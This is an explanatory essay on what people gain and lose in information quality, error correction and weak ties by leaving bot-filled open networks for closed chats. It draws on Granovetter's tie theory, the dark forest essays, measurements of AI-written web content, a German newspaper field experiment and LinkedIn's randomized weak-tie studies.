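# What people would lose and gain in knowledge by leaving bot-filled open networks for closed circles of trust

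## Open networks, closed trust networks and the ties between people

In an open network, strangers can reach, read and answer one another without any member having to admit them. Public forums and most large social media platforms are open networks. A closed trust network, such as a private chat or an invitation-only forum, admits only people its members already know or vouch for. Since 2019 several writers on internet culture have described a retreat from open networks into closed ones, and since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 they have linked this retreat more closely with AI.

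Synthetic content is AI-generated text, images, audio or video, and a person can post it under her own name. Bots are accounts run by software, and a crude bot may only repost what people wrote. An open network has reached bot saturation when automated accounts produce so much of its content that readers cannot assume a person is behind it.

Ruth, a hypothetical patient with high blood pressure, has for years read a public forum where patients, a few pharmacists and many cranks argue about treatments. Lately the replies sound alike, new accounts keep praising the same supplement, and she no longer believes she is talking to people. She moves to a private chat of twelve friends, including herself. The move changes what she hears about her condition and who can notice when she or a friend gets something wrong. It also changes where she gets her idea of people who disagree with her, for example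 about vaccines, because few of them are in the chat.

Whether she is right about the bots affects what she gains by leaving more than what she loses, since she gives up the pharmacists either way. If automated accounts do fill the forum, she escapes them, but if the repetitive posters were just dull people, she gains very little.

### Ties, bridges and holes

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the usual definition of the strength of a tie in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). It combines the time two people spend on each other, the emotional intensity of the relation, how far they confide in each other, and the services they exchange. A strong tie is a close relation with frequent contact and many shared acquaintances. A weak tie is a distant one with little contact or few shared acquaintances. Ruth has strong ties to her friends in the chat and a weak one to Tom, a hospital pharmacist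 from the forum whom she messages a few times a year.

Granovetter also set a lower limit on what counts as a tie. In his sense, two people who know each other's names but hardly interact have no tie, and neither do neighbours who only nod to each other or a newspaper vendor and a regular customer. Most of what Ruth read on the forum came from people with whom she had no tie by this definition. By leaving, she loses some weak ties and also contact with these strangers, a separate loss to which research on weak ties applies only indirectly.

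The two groups can be drawn as dots on a sheet of paper, with a line between every two people who know each other. The twelve members of the chat all know one another, which makes 66 lines. Tom and seven colleagues also all know one another, which makes 28. One more line connects Ruth to Tom. That line is a bridge, a tie between two groups that otherwise have little or no contact. The gap between two such groups is a structural hole, and people whose ties span one, like Ruth and Tom, are brokers. The friends and the pharmacists may be well aware that the other group exists. *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, by the sociologist Ronald Burt, describes how people on either side of a hole attend to their own activities and miss what goes on across it.

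If the line between two of the friends is erased, any of the ten others can still pass a message between them. The line between Ruth and Tom, one of 95 on the sheet, is the only link between the friends and the pharmacists, so erasing it cuts off all 96 pairs of a friend and a pharmacist. If Ruth and Tom met only on the forum, her leaving it may well erase that line.

In graph theory, a bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two points, but real networks usually have some roundabout route. Granovetter therefore added the "local bridge", which he measured by the number of steps in the shortest detour around it. If one of Ruth's friends had a cousin who knew one of Tom's colleagues, a message could get from Ruth to Tom in four steps, through the friend, the cousin and the colleague, so her tie to Tom would be a local bridge of degree four. The longer the detour, the more the tie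 matters. Granovetter argued that such ties are nearly always weak ones, which is why people who retreat to close friends could lose more than they would expect from the number of ties they give up.

Closure is the degree to which a person's contacts also know one another. Counting only the people on the sheet, Ruth has twelve contacts including Tom, and 55 of the 66 possible pairs among them know each other. Without him, she has eleven contacts, and all 55 pairs know each other. The sociologist James Coleman, whose argument Burt sets out, saw two advantages in closure. A person can rely on a friend to follow the news for her, and people who all know one another can punish whoever cheats, which makes trust less risky. Coleman's examples include the wholesale diamond market and savings clubs whose members take turns receiving the pot.

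A closed chat tends to gather people who resemble each other. Sociologists call the tendency to form ties with similar people homophily, and Granovetter cited several studies in which people with stronger ties were more alike.

### From the dark forest to the dead forest

Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of Kickstarter, gave the retreat from open networks its best-known image, the dark forest, in a newsletter he sent to 500 people in May 2019. He took it from the novelist Liu Cixin, in whose science fiction the universe seems empty because every civilization that wants to survive keeps quiet, like animals at night when predators are out. Strickler (2019), in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*, wrote that people online were hiding in the same way from ads, tracking, trolling and hype. They had moved to newsletters, podcasts, Slack channels, text groups and invite-only message boards, where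 search engines don't index what they say and nobody scores it. He doesn't list bots among the reasons. His refuges also include more than closed trust networks, since anyone can subscribe to a podcast. They all have a limited audience, so a bad joke does less harm to the person who tells it and a good one brings less reward.

Strickler had left the big platforms and was happier for it, but he spent the second half of the essay doubting the choice. Even if many people left, he reasoned, the remaining voices would have nearly as large an audience to influence. He compared those leaving to the hippies of the 1970s, who turned to self-improvement while the winners of the culture wars took over society. The argument depends on critics leaving faster than the audience, and Strickler had no figures on who was leaving. Still, when Ruth leaves, the forum loses someone who might have told the next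 newcomer that the supplement does not work, and she will not feel that loss herself.

Later that month the writer Venkatesh Rao gave these spaces a second name, the cozyweb, in *The Extended Internet Universe* (Rao, 2019). People there share content by copying text, pictures and screenshots from one chat and pasting them into another, whereas users of the public web follow links to published pages. Rao observed that these groups have better tools for keeping people out than for linking to one another, and that much of what they hold is hard to search and easy to lose. He did not discuss how this affects mistakes, but a publisher can correct a mistake on a linked page, while a screenshot of that page keeps it.

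Rao also held that online content can have any two of three properties: free, open to the public, and good. On that view, Ruth's forum was bound to suffer in quality because it was free and open, and her chat can be good because it is closed to the public. Wikipedia is hard to reconcile with this rule because it is free, open, and often good.

In January 2023, *The Dark Forest and Generative AI* (Appleton, 2023) made bots central to the story. Maggie Appleton, a designer who had trained as an anthropologist, reversed Strickler's picture, so that the dark forest became the open web itself and people hid from it in Rao's cozyweb. She expected language models to flood public pages with fluent, generic text because it cost so little to produce. At a price she quoted in a later talk, $0.002 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a hundred articles of a thousand words cost well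 under a dollar. She expected readers to begin doubting everybody, so that people would have to prove they were not machines. Appleton called this a reverse Turing test, since in the original test a machine tries to pass for a person.

Some of her suggestions for passing the test have held up better than others. She recommended concrete local detail, original thinking and slang too new for a model's training data, partly because she thought models could not consult outside sources. By April, in the talk that grew out of the essay, Appleton (2023) was describing models that search the web and run code, and she expected audio and video to work as proof of being human for perhaps another six to twelve months. She had more confidence in meeting face to face. Two people who have met in person can each confirm that the other is real and vouch for everyone else they have met, and a network of trust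 spreads from there.

This is the clearest explanation in the debate of why bot saturation would push people into closed trust networks in particular. Appleton acknowledged that people with disabilities, carers, parents of small children and people who cannot afford to live in a city would lose out, because they meet fewer others in person who can vouch for them. She also regretted that the groups hide what they know in private databases that outsiders cannot search.

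In July 2026, *Dead Forest Theory* (Rao, 2026) took the dark forest idea further. People in a dark forest still share one world but choose silence, whereas Rao argued that private groups are becoming "causally disconnected". Each has its own vocabulary, jokes, pecking order and history, so an outsider can read the words in a leaked chat log without sharing the life they belong to. Rao compared the edge of such a group to the event horizon of a black hole, from which no signal returns. Each retreat also makes public life poorer, which strengthens the incentive for the next. Rao blamed recommendation algorithms, surveillance and culture wars for the collapse, and thought that it was already under way when language models arrived.

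In terms of the sheet of paper, Rao is describing dense clusters of dots with hardly any lines between them. He published the essay in an AI-assisted section of his newsletter, gave no data on whether the lines have disappeared, and conceded that some people live in several groups at once and build occasional bridges. That concession greatly weakens his black hole comparison, because one shared member is enough to carry news between two chats, even if each has its own private jokes. The claim holds up better in a more modest form, that bridges may be getting rarer and what crosses them may arrive without its context. One reader replied to Rao that people have always contested the public sphere and that rumours of its death are premature.

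More than a year earlier, Erin Kissane had objected to the whole picture. In her essay *Against the Dark Forest* (wrecka.ge, 2024), she accepted that retreat works for people who already have money, standing in their field and friends who will help them if they get into trouble. But she argued that young people who still have to find readers, customers or colleagues need the open network, and would face a worse one than established people did. She added that broad connection becomes vital in disasters, and Granovetter had likewise remarked that even negligible ties may matter then.

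Kissane also traced much of the abuse to how a few companies built their platforms and spent their money, rather than to human nature. If the abuse came only from human nature, she wrote, a full retreat would be the only reasonable course. At one time, more than 90 percent of Facebook's users were outside the United States and Canada, but the company gave them 13 percent of its moderation resources. Governments and engineers can reconfigure or replace such platforms, so Kissane saw the real choice as whether to build better places.

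Kissane's case is strong for trolling and pile-ons, which platform design can reward or discourage. It is weaker for bot saturation, because cheap, convincing agents can join a well-designed forum as easily as a bad one unless the forum has a way to tell them from people. She seems to have seen this problem, since she praised Appleton for describing how few ways there are to handle the damage.

### Information quality, error correction and polarization

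Ruth's move has at least three outcomes, and some could improve while others get worse. Most of these essays treat the open web as one thing that gets better or worse.

Information quality depends on how accurate the claims that reach a person are and how much of what she needs to know reaches her. Suppose Ruth saw a hundred health claims a week on the forum, thirty of them false, and now sees ten in the chat, one of them false. The false share has fallen from 30 percent to 10, but the number of true claims has fallen from seventy to nine, and a recall of her tablets could be among the sixty-one she no longer sees.

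Error correction is the process in which someone challenges a false belief in a network and a true one replaces it. Someone has to know that the claim is false, see it, say so and be believed. A larger network is more likely to include someone who knows. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of knowing that some claim about a drug is false, the chance that at least one of Ruth's eleven friends knows it is 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10 percent. For a forum thread with 500 readers it is above 99 percent. But if 450 of the 500 are bots that correct nothing, the chance that one of the remaining fifty people knows drops to about 40 percent. This calculation overstates the chat's chances, because friends tend to know the same things. It also leaves out whether a correction is believed, and here the chat may well have the advantage, since Ruth has little reason to accept a correction from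 an account that she takes for a bot.

Polarization means that groups grow further apart in their opinions (issue polarization) or come to dislike each other more (affective polarization). In the chat, Ruth may hear fewer arguments against her views and drift further from people who disagree with her. She will also see fewer of their insults, so she could end up disagreeing with them more but disliking them less. She could also come to dislike them more if her friends spend their evenings mocking people none of them talks to. Coleman stressed the trust that closure produces, but Burt reports that closure is just as strongly associated with distrust and character assassination.

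Manipulation can damage all three outcomes. Kissane describes organized operations that fake overwhelming support for an idea, or that pose as members of a group and post stupid or dangerous things to discredit it. In her talk, Appleton imagined an AI version in which a lobby for gene editing runs 1,000 agents, each with its own website and social media accounts, and has them appear on one another's podcasts. The maker of Ruth's supplement could do the same on a smaller scale, and its false praise would lower the quality of what she reads. Fifty accounts jeering at the one pharmacist who objects would make a correct objection look eccentric, and might drive the pharmacist away. Accounts posing as contemptuous doctors or deranged vaccine sceptics would make each camp think worse of the other than its real members would. Moderators who check accounts one at a time could miss all this, because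 each account behaves plausibly and the deception is that they appear to be many separate people who agree.

A closed chat keeps such accounts out as long as its members vouch carefully, but what the accounts have written can still get in. Ruth's friends read public pages and paste things from them into the chat, so a claim that began with one of the maker's bots can reach her from somebody she has known for years.

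## Whether fear of fakes makes people withdraw

Ruth left her forum because she thought bots had taken it over. Her departure is part of a wider retreat only if open networks hold a lot of synthetic content, many people are withdrawing from them, and the synthetic content is one reason they are withdrawing. The evidence is strongest for the first of these claims and weakest for the last.

### How much of the web is synthetic

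In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. They used detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of text written by language models. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

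Detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI text, and the estimate depends on correcting for both errors. Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector, Open Pangram, on pages from before 2022, when hardly anybody was publishing AI text. It flagged 4.5 percent of the English pages and 28.5 percent of the pages that mixed English with another language. They also tested it on collections whose origin they knew, where it caught about 73 percent of the fully AI-generated English text but only 36 percent of the AI text in other languages.

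If the detector flags 25 percent of a set of English pages and p is the true share of AI pages, then 0.25 = 0.73p + 0.045(1 − p), where 0.73 and 0.045 are the shares of AI and human pages it flags, and p is about 30 percent. On mixed-language pages, a 25 percent flag rate would be no sign of AI, because the detector flags more than 25 percent of human pages of that kind. The real model makes this correction separately for many kinds of page and adds a second detector for English. It probably underestimates the share of AI pages, because the two detectors tend to miss the same AI text. The estimate for pages without any English, 17 percent compared with 33 percent for purely English ones, is less reliable, because the test collection covers only some languages and its AI text comes from models of 2023.

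In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research institute, used the same archive and detector but found a much lower share, with signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. Part of the gap comes from how they counted. They did not correct for AI text the detector missed, though correcting at the rate above would raise their figure only to about 13 percent. They also set a stricter cut-off. According to Pew's methodology, Open Pangram flagged only around 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, so it presumably missed more AI text too. Visokay and colleagues also dropped every page with less than 500 characters of text, which Pew's researchers do not mention doing. The plausible range for English pages is a tenth to a third, depending largely on how much AI editing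 makes a page count as AI-written.

A snapshot of the web also contains many pages published before ChatGPT's release. Among pages dated after it, Pew found signs of AI on 35 percent, but only 10 to 15 percent of all pages carry a date, and those may be unusual. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same share for newly published websites by mid-2025, using monthly samples from the Internet Archive. It also tests six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web. According to The Decoder, the tests supported only the beliefs that text has become more uniform and more cheerful, and not the common fear that it has become less accurate. Ruth's complaint that the replies sound alike fits the finding on uniformity, but it is no reason to think more of them are false.

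AI text has spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many important sites link to them. On the least connected sites, such as those of a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, 27.5 percent of pages contained AI text, compared with 11.6 percent on the few hundred most connected, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. About 6 percent of pages on American government and university domains contained AI text, compared with nearly 30 percent on .com. A patient who reads about blood pressure tablets on a government site is therefore still mostly reading text written by people.

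None of this covers the platforms that people are supposedly fleeing. Common Crawl cannot collect posts behind a login or on sites that block it, and detectors are unreliable on short comments. The main figures for social media come from Pangram, the company that makes the detector. Since April 2026 it has offered a browser extension that checks posts as a person scrolls past them, and users who agreed to share their results supplied about a million posts from five platforms, as 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* describes. The Decoder published the shares that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated between April and June:

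| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Pangram sells AI detection, so it gains from alarming numbers, and the claim that its detector wrongly flags only one human text in 10,000 comes from the company itself. Its chief executive, Max Spero, called the figures a lower bound, because people who install a detector probably block AI posters more than others do. That is plausible, but these people may also follow unusual accounts, which could push the figures either way. An average over the five platforms would also mislead, because LinkedIn supplied a third of the posts that the extension scanned and 62 percent of those it flagged, according to PPC Land.

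The LinkedIn figure is also weak evidence of bot saturation. People there post under their own names and list their employers, and Pangram observed that they use AI more readily in professional settings than on casual or anonymous platforms. A real person usually posts the AI text. Ruth's forum is more like Reddit, where Pangram classed 3 percent of shorter posts as AI. Reddit does have her supplement problem, since companies plant praise of their products there, hoping AI search tools will pick it up. A small share of posts can cause this problem if they all promote the same product.

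Fortune (2026) reported that bots made 61.9 percent of the requests that Cloudflare, a company that carries a large part of web traffic, counted in August. This often-repeated figure measures requests rather than content. A crawler that fetches Ruth's old thread a thousand times adds a thousand requests to the count but no replies to the thread.

### Posting less, visiting less and moving to private chats

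Ruth stopped posting, stopped visiting and moved to a chat, all in one week. Other people may do only one of these things, and the best evidence is about posting. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2026 that about half of adult social media users post, comment or share, down from 61 percent in 2024. People who have stopped posting may still read every evening. The Ofcom figures are taken from the online magazine Thred, which summarised the Guardian's report.

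However, people who keep reading but stop posting no longer correct errors. In the thread with only fifty real readers, the chance that at least one of them knew a claim to be false was about 40 percent. If only half of them ever post, the chance that one knows and is willing to say so falls to about 22 percent. But a minority wrote most posts long before ChatGPT. Hutchinson (2026), in *Social media is becoming less social*, recalls that in 2019 a tenth of Twitter's users wrote about 80 percent of the tweets. The effect on error correction therefore depends largely on which people have gone quiet, and a national percentage doesn't show that.

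There is less reason to think that people are visiting social media less. In 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn't Real*, even a critic of the platforms accepts that they have more users than ever, although Meta recently reported its first decline, of 20 million. The critic was answering the design professor Ruby Thelot, who had cited a survey of 30,886 customers in which satisfaction with social media rose to 75 out of 100. That survey asked about things like loading speed and ease of navigation. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 52 percent said they spent too much time on social media and 35 percent said it stressed them. Both results can be true, because people stay on platforms they dislike when they need them for jobs, town announcements or the school's parent group.

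The evidence is weakest for a move into private groups. Hutchinson says that people increasingly share updates with close friends in direct messages, and Thred's writer finds the group chat a more natural place to talk. Neither reports how many people have replaced an open network with a closed one. People who send more private messages but still read the same public feeds have added a closed circle without giving up their weak ties.

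### Politics, performance and strangers' videos

People were retreating from open networks before synthetic text flooded them. Strickler described the retreat in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and blamed ads, tracking and trolling. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, writing in Reason, an American libertarian magazine, blames politics. Her example is a video of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez dancing on a rooftop as a student in 2010, when thousands of people were making such videos for fun. Few people noticed it until 2019, when she had entered Congress and an anonymous account used it to mock her. Anyone who saw that happen had good reason to post less, even without bots. One example can't show how common this reaction was, but politics is a plausible cause of the retreat, and it predates the spread of synthetic text.

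Thred attributes the withdrawal to pressure to perform, with people holding back a joke because it might lose them a job, a flat or a partner three years later, and because the algorithm will bury it unless they are funny or good-looking enough. Hutchinson reported a similar finding from a survey of 1,000 Americans by Incogni, a company that sells privacy services. Fifty-five percent said they were posting less than five years earlier, and many felt pressure to post. The survey is weak evidence because Incogni profits when people worry about what they have put online, and respondents were comparing themselves from memory with 2021, when the pandemic still kept many of them at home.

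Feeds have also changed. Hutchinson describes a shift from friends' updates to entertainment, short video and whatever an algorithm selects. Once strangers' clips fill the feed, fewer of Ruth's friends see what she posts, so she has less reason to post. The effect of this change is hard to separate from that of synthetic content, since AI makes clips for such a feed cheaper to produce. Comparing platforms is one way to separate the two effects. If fakes were driving people out, LinkedIn and Medium should be losing posters faster than Reddit, other things being equal. A single figure for all British social media users, like Ofcom's, does not allow that comparison.

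One experiment suggests why synthetic content might put people off. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025), 680 Americans in groups of five discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had one of four AI tools, such as a chat assistant or suggested replies, and others had none. Comments were longer with every tool, averaging 29 words with the chat assistant and 19 without AI. With two of the tools, participants rated the comments they read as less informative and of lower quality. But those who had the chat assistant or suggested replies became more inclined to say that AI would help them join discussions online. AI may therefore draw in hesitant writers while putting readers off, so it could either increase or reduce posting overall.

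Participants also guessed which of the others were using AI. They suspected around 40 percent in groups that had an AI tool and 13.8 percent in groups that had none. Some people in the latter groups may have secretly used a chatbot in another window, but many of these suspicions were probably mistaken. So Ruth could come to distrust a forum full of people, and fear of fakes could drive people away even if there were few fakes. The experiment cannot show whether this would happen, because it lasted half an hour and gave participants no closed chat to move to.

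### What readers of a German newspaper did

In a field experiment reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) raised the fear of fakes among randomly chosen people and then tracked their behaviour for months. They worked with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, which has about 285,000 online subscribers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited its subscribers by email, and one in a hundred visitors to its website by pop-up, to take a short quiz. The plan registered in *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025) was for 20,000 participants, and 17,199 took part, 16,195 of them subscribers.

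A computer assigned each participant to one of two quizzes. One group saw three pairs of pictures and tried to identify which were AI-generated, getting 28 percent of the answers right. The control group saw similar pairs of real pictures and tried to name the countries where they were taken, getting 88 percent right. Both groups then answered questions about misinformation and about their trust in six sources. Afterwards, the newspaper could follow about 6,000 of the participants on its own site.

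The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations, although almost everybody was already very concerned. It lowered trust in all six sources, by about 0.1 standard deviations overall. In the fuller results that Campante and colleagues (2026) presented under the same title, the control group rated the Süddeutsche Zeitung at 2.91 on a scale that ends at 3, and the quiz lowered that by 0.02, equivalent to one reader in fifty marking the newspaper down by one step. Ratings of Instagram and the tabloid Bild started far lower and fell more than twice as much. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), an online experiment by researchers at the University of Amsterdam, found an effect in the same direction, with information about generative AI making news less believable.

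Yet in the three days after the quiz, the readers whose trust had fallen visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 percent more often than the control group, or about 0.11 extra visits a day on top of 4.7. The difference shrank week by week, and after the fifth day it was too small to tell from chance. It came entirely from heavy readers, those with more than eleven visits a day, who added about a quarter of a visit. The extra visits were largely to politics and economic news, and visits to sport did not increase.

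The effect on subscriptions took longer to appear and lasted longer. After five months, about 4 in 100 people in the control group had cancelled, compared with about 3 in 100 of those who took the AI quiz. Campante and colleagues estimate the newspaper's gain at €456,000 a year. The quiz did not change how much readers said they were willing to pay.

The AI quiz was much harder than the control quiz, and a hard quiz on any subject might make people curious or stubborn. Campante and colleagues checked this within the control group, where people who thought their quiz was hard behaved no differently afterwards from those who thought it easy. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because few people found the control quiz hard. The alarm also seems to wear off. In a follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026, the quiz no longer had a measurable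 effect on concern or trust. The same team has since run a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers, which the AEA RCT Registry lists as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). This time some readers received an article on how to recognise fake videos, so the newspaper was offering help along with the warning. The registry entry gives no results.

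### Why trust can fall while use rises

Campante and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. In it, readers want accurate information and rely less on a source whose errors tend to be larger, as measured by their variance. Fakes increase this variance for every source, but a newspaper with picture editors and reporters can prevent part of the increase.

Suppose, for illustration, that a newspaper's errors have a variance of 1 and Instagram's a variance of 3, and that a reader divides her attention in inverse proportion to these variances, so the newspaper gets 75 percent. If fakes add 4 to both variances, the newspaper's share drops to 58 percent. But if its staff catch most of the fakes, so that its variance rises only to 2 while Instagram's rises to 7, its share goes up to 78 percent. In that case the reader is right to trust the newspaper less than before but use it more, because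 Instagram has got worse by a larger amount. The experiment is consistent with this model but does not test all of it. The newspaper could track visits only to its own pages, so nobody knows whether the same readers spent less time on Instagram.

For the same reason, the experiment is not direct evidence that people retreat from open networks. The frightened people in it turned to a newspaper they already read and trusted almost completely, and 94 percent of them were paying for it. Someone who distrusts newspapers may react differently. Campante and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone sent more messages to friends.

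In this model, Ruth's friends would do better than a newspaper on claims about their own experience and worse on pictures from the web. When a friend describes how the tablets made her dizzy, Ruth knows who is speaking, and fakes add almost nothing to the error. When the friend pastes in a picture from the web, Ruth knows who sent it but not who made it. The friend can't check it any better than Ruth can, and readers of a serious newspaper got 28 percent right.

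The two retreats also affect a person's connections differently. A newspaper's reporters gather news from strangers, and anyone can buy a copy, so a pharmacist who has never met the editor can spot a mistake and write in. Its readers need not know or resemble one another. If Ruth had responded to her doubts about the forum by subscribing to a newspaper, she would probably still have heard about a recall of her tablets, and about people who disagree with her on vaccines. But she would have given up the chance to ask questions about her own prescription, which Tom the pharmacist could answer.

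## What weak ties carry: LinkedIn's experiments on 20 million people

Granovetter argued in 1973 that news from outside a person's own circle comes mostly through acquaintances. For Ruth, that means people like Tom, the pharmacist, whom she writes to a few times a year, even though the friends she writes to most days seem the obvious people to keep. Granovetter's argument starts from the way friendships cluster, and nobody tested it in a very large experiment for nearly fifty years.

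### Why bridges are nearly always weak

Granovetter started from the hypothesis that the stronger the tie between two people, the more contacts they share. One reason is the time friends spend together. If Ruth spends 60 percent of her free time with her friend Anna and 40 percent with her friend Carol, and plans the two independently, all three will be together 24 percent of the time, so Anna and Carol will get to know each other. Close friends also tend to be alike, so Anna and Carol will probably get on. If they don't, each will feel some strain at disliking a good friend of Ruth's.

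It should therefore be rare for two people to both have a strong tie to Ruth but no tie to each other. Granovetter called this pattern the forbidden triad and assumed, for the sake of argument, that it never occurs. If Ruth and Tom become close friends, Tom must then also come to know Anna, because Ruth is close to her. News can now pass between Ruth and Tom through Anna, so their tie is no longer the only path between the friends and the pharmacists, and is no longer a bridge. By the same reasoning, a strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has another close friend. All other bridges are weak ties, but many weak ties are not bridges. For example, two members of the chat who seldom speak to each other have a weak tie, but the chat already connects them.

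Real friendships sometimes break the rule, but Granovetter cited an analysis of 651 charts of who chose whom, and in 90 percent of them these exceptions were rarer than expected by chance.

By this argument, if Ruth tells her friends a rumour and they tell theirs, many people hear it two or three times but it reaches few new people. If people also lose a little interest with each retelling, the rumour dies within a few circles. Granovetter found support in a Michigan junior high school, where 851 pupils had ranked their eight best friends. Researchers picked a few pupils at random, listed their first and second choices, then those pupils' first and second choices, and went on until no new names appeared. They repeated this with lower-ranked friends. First and second choices led to the fewest pupils, and seventh and eighth choices to the most.

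### How 54 people heard about their jobs

Duncan Watts, in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, describes Granovetter's famous paper as almost entirely qualitative, with only a handful of statistics. The best known come from interviews with professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Granovetter asked the 54 who had heard of their job through a contact how often they saw that person at the time. Nine said at least twice a week, 30 said less than that but more than once a year, and 15 said once a year or less. When he asked whether a friend had told them, many corrected him: "Not a friend, an acquaintance."

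The middle answer is broad enough to include someone who had lunch with the contact every Friday. Only the 15 contacts in the bottom category were clearly weak ties.

Another objection, which Granovetter credits in a footnote to his colleague Donald Light, was that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job news would arrive through them even if they had no special advantage. Suppose each job changer saw ten contacts often and ninety less often. The ten supplied 17 percent of the jobs, or 1.7 percent each, while the ninety supplied 83 percent, or 0.9 percent each. In this invented example, a strong tie is nearly twice as useful as a weak one. Granovetter couldn't settle the point because he had no figures on how many acquaintances people have, but he thought close friends' greater eagerness to help should have made up for their small number.

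The objection matters less for Ruth than it seems, because she gives up nearly all her weak ties at once. If the ninety together supply most of her news, she loses most of it, however little each one supplied. The objection has more force for someone deciding which single tie to add, and LinkedIn could test that.

### What random recommendations changed

Large studies of Facebook users later seemed to support Light, since people were more likely to join a firm where they had a strong tie than one where they had a weak tie, but these studies measured correlations. Two people who trained together share many contacts and may well end up at the same firm without either helping the other, and somebody who plans to join a friend's firm will message that friend more beforehand. Strong ties would then be correlated with job moves even if they caused none.

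Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues got round this problem in *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022) by using data from LinkedIn, the networking site for work. Its "People You May Know" feature recommends new contacts, and the company regularly tests different versions of the algorithm on randomly chosen members. The number of mutual contacts is one of the algorithm's most important inputs, so some versions led members to form more weak ties than others did. The researchers, two of whom were current or former LinkedIn employees, analysed two past waves of these trials. The 2015 wave involved over 4 million members, who formed more than 19 million new ties. The 2019 wave involved more than 16 million members, who formed about 2 billion ties, sent 70 million job applications and started 600,000 new jobs.

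The team counted a "job transmission" when a member joined a company at least a year after one of her contacts had, provided the two had been connected for at least a year before her move. The researchers couldn't see what passed between them, so they counted a recommendation to the boss the same as a tip about a vacancy.

The researchers estimated how many extra weak and strong ties each version of the algorithm produced, then measured how job moves changed with those extra ties alone. Suppose a million members get version A and a million get version B, and the version A group forms one extra weak tie per person and makes 1,000 more job moves. Because members are assigned at random, the two groups are on average equally ambitious, sociable and qualified. The extra ties therefore explain the extra moves, at a rate of one move per thousand ties. This reasoning would fail if the versions affected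 job moves in some other way, so the researchers checked that they had not changed how much members posted or messaged one another.

When Rajkumar and colleagues correlated tie strength with job moves, strong ties appeared more useful for changing jobs, as on Facebook, but relatively weak ties were more useful when they used only the random variation from LinkedIn's experiments. The two methods gave opposite results for the same members on the same site, which is a good reason to distrust the earlier correlations.

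### The most useful ties are moderately weak

The researchers measured the strength of a tie in two ways. One depends on shared contacts:

strength = M / (Di + Dj − M − 2)

Here M is the number of contacts that two people share, and Di and Dj are the total numbers of contacts each of them has. The denominator counts everyone who knows at least one of the two, excluding the pair. Adding the two totals counts the shared contacts twice, so we subtract M once, and we subtract 2 because each person is on the other's list. Two members who have 200 and 150 contacts and share 10 have a tie of strength 10/338, or about 0.03. In Ruth's network, she has 12 contacts, each of her friends has 11, and she shares 10 with each friend, so those ties have a strength of 10/11, or 0.91. Her tie to Tom has a strength of zero because they share no contacts.

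The chance that a new tie leads to a job rises with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, and then falls. In a commentary on the study in *Science*, Wang and Uzzi (2022) point out that a tie with ten mutual contacts is nearly twice as likely to lead to a job as a tie with one. A tie with one mutual contact is still more likely to lead to a job than a tie with 25 or more. Wang and Uzzi suggest that people are readier to help someone they have something in common with, but that people with too much in common have no new information to share. These results come from the smaller 2015 wave, and even at the peak, well under 1 percent of ties led to a job.

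The other measure was the number of messages that two people exchanged. By this measure, the weakest ties helped most, the strongest helped least, and those in between differed little. This result is less certain because members could start messaging only after they had connected, and the experiments did not randomize how much they messaged. Together, the two measures suggest that the most helpful tie is someone with whom a person shares about ten contacts but rarely talks, such as a former colleague from another department.

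The advantage of weak ties also varied by industry. In the 2019 wave, weak ties led to more job applications in industries that use a lot of software or allow remote work, while strong ties led to more in less digital industries. The team used applications here because too little time had passed to observe job moves.

### Where a closed circle draws the line

Ten mutual contacts can mean an overlap of 3 percent on LinkedIn, but they mean 91 percent in Ruth's chat. Nobody in the chat resembles the moderately weak ties that were most useful on LinkedIn. By keeping only her friends, Ruth loses those ties along with the strangers and is left with the kind that was least useful there.

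An invitation-only forum of several hundred people could lose much less. An existing member vouches for each newcomer, so the newcomer knows at least one person inside and probably several, and the forum fills up with friends of friends. The strangers it turns away have no mutual contacts with its members, and on LinkedIn ties without mutual contacts were less useful than moderately weak ones. Granovetter's simple contrast between strong and weak ties leaves out this advantage of vouching.

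The experiments are only partly comparable to a retreat into closed circles, because they added ties rather than removing them. US participants already had several hundred contacts on average, and gaining one more probably matters less than falling from several hundred to eleven would, so the results may understate the loss. They may also overstate it, because people join LinkedIn partly to be found by employers, and the members who saw the recommendations were more active job seekers than other members. All the trials took place before ChatGPT, when a new contact was much more likely to have written her own messages.

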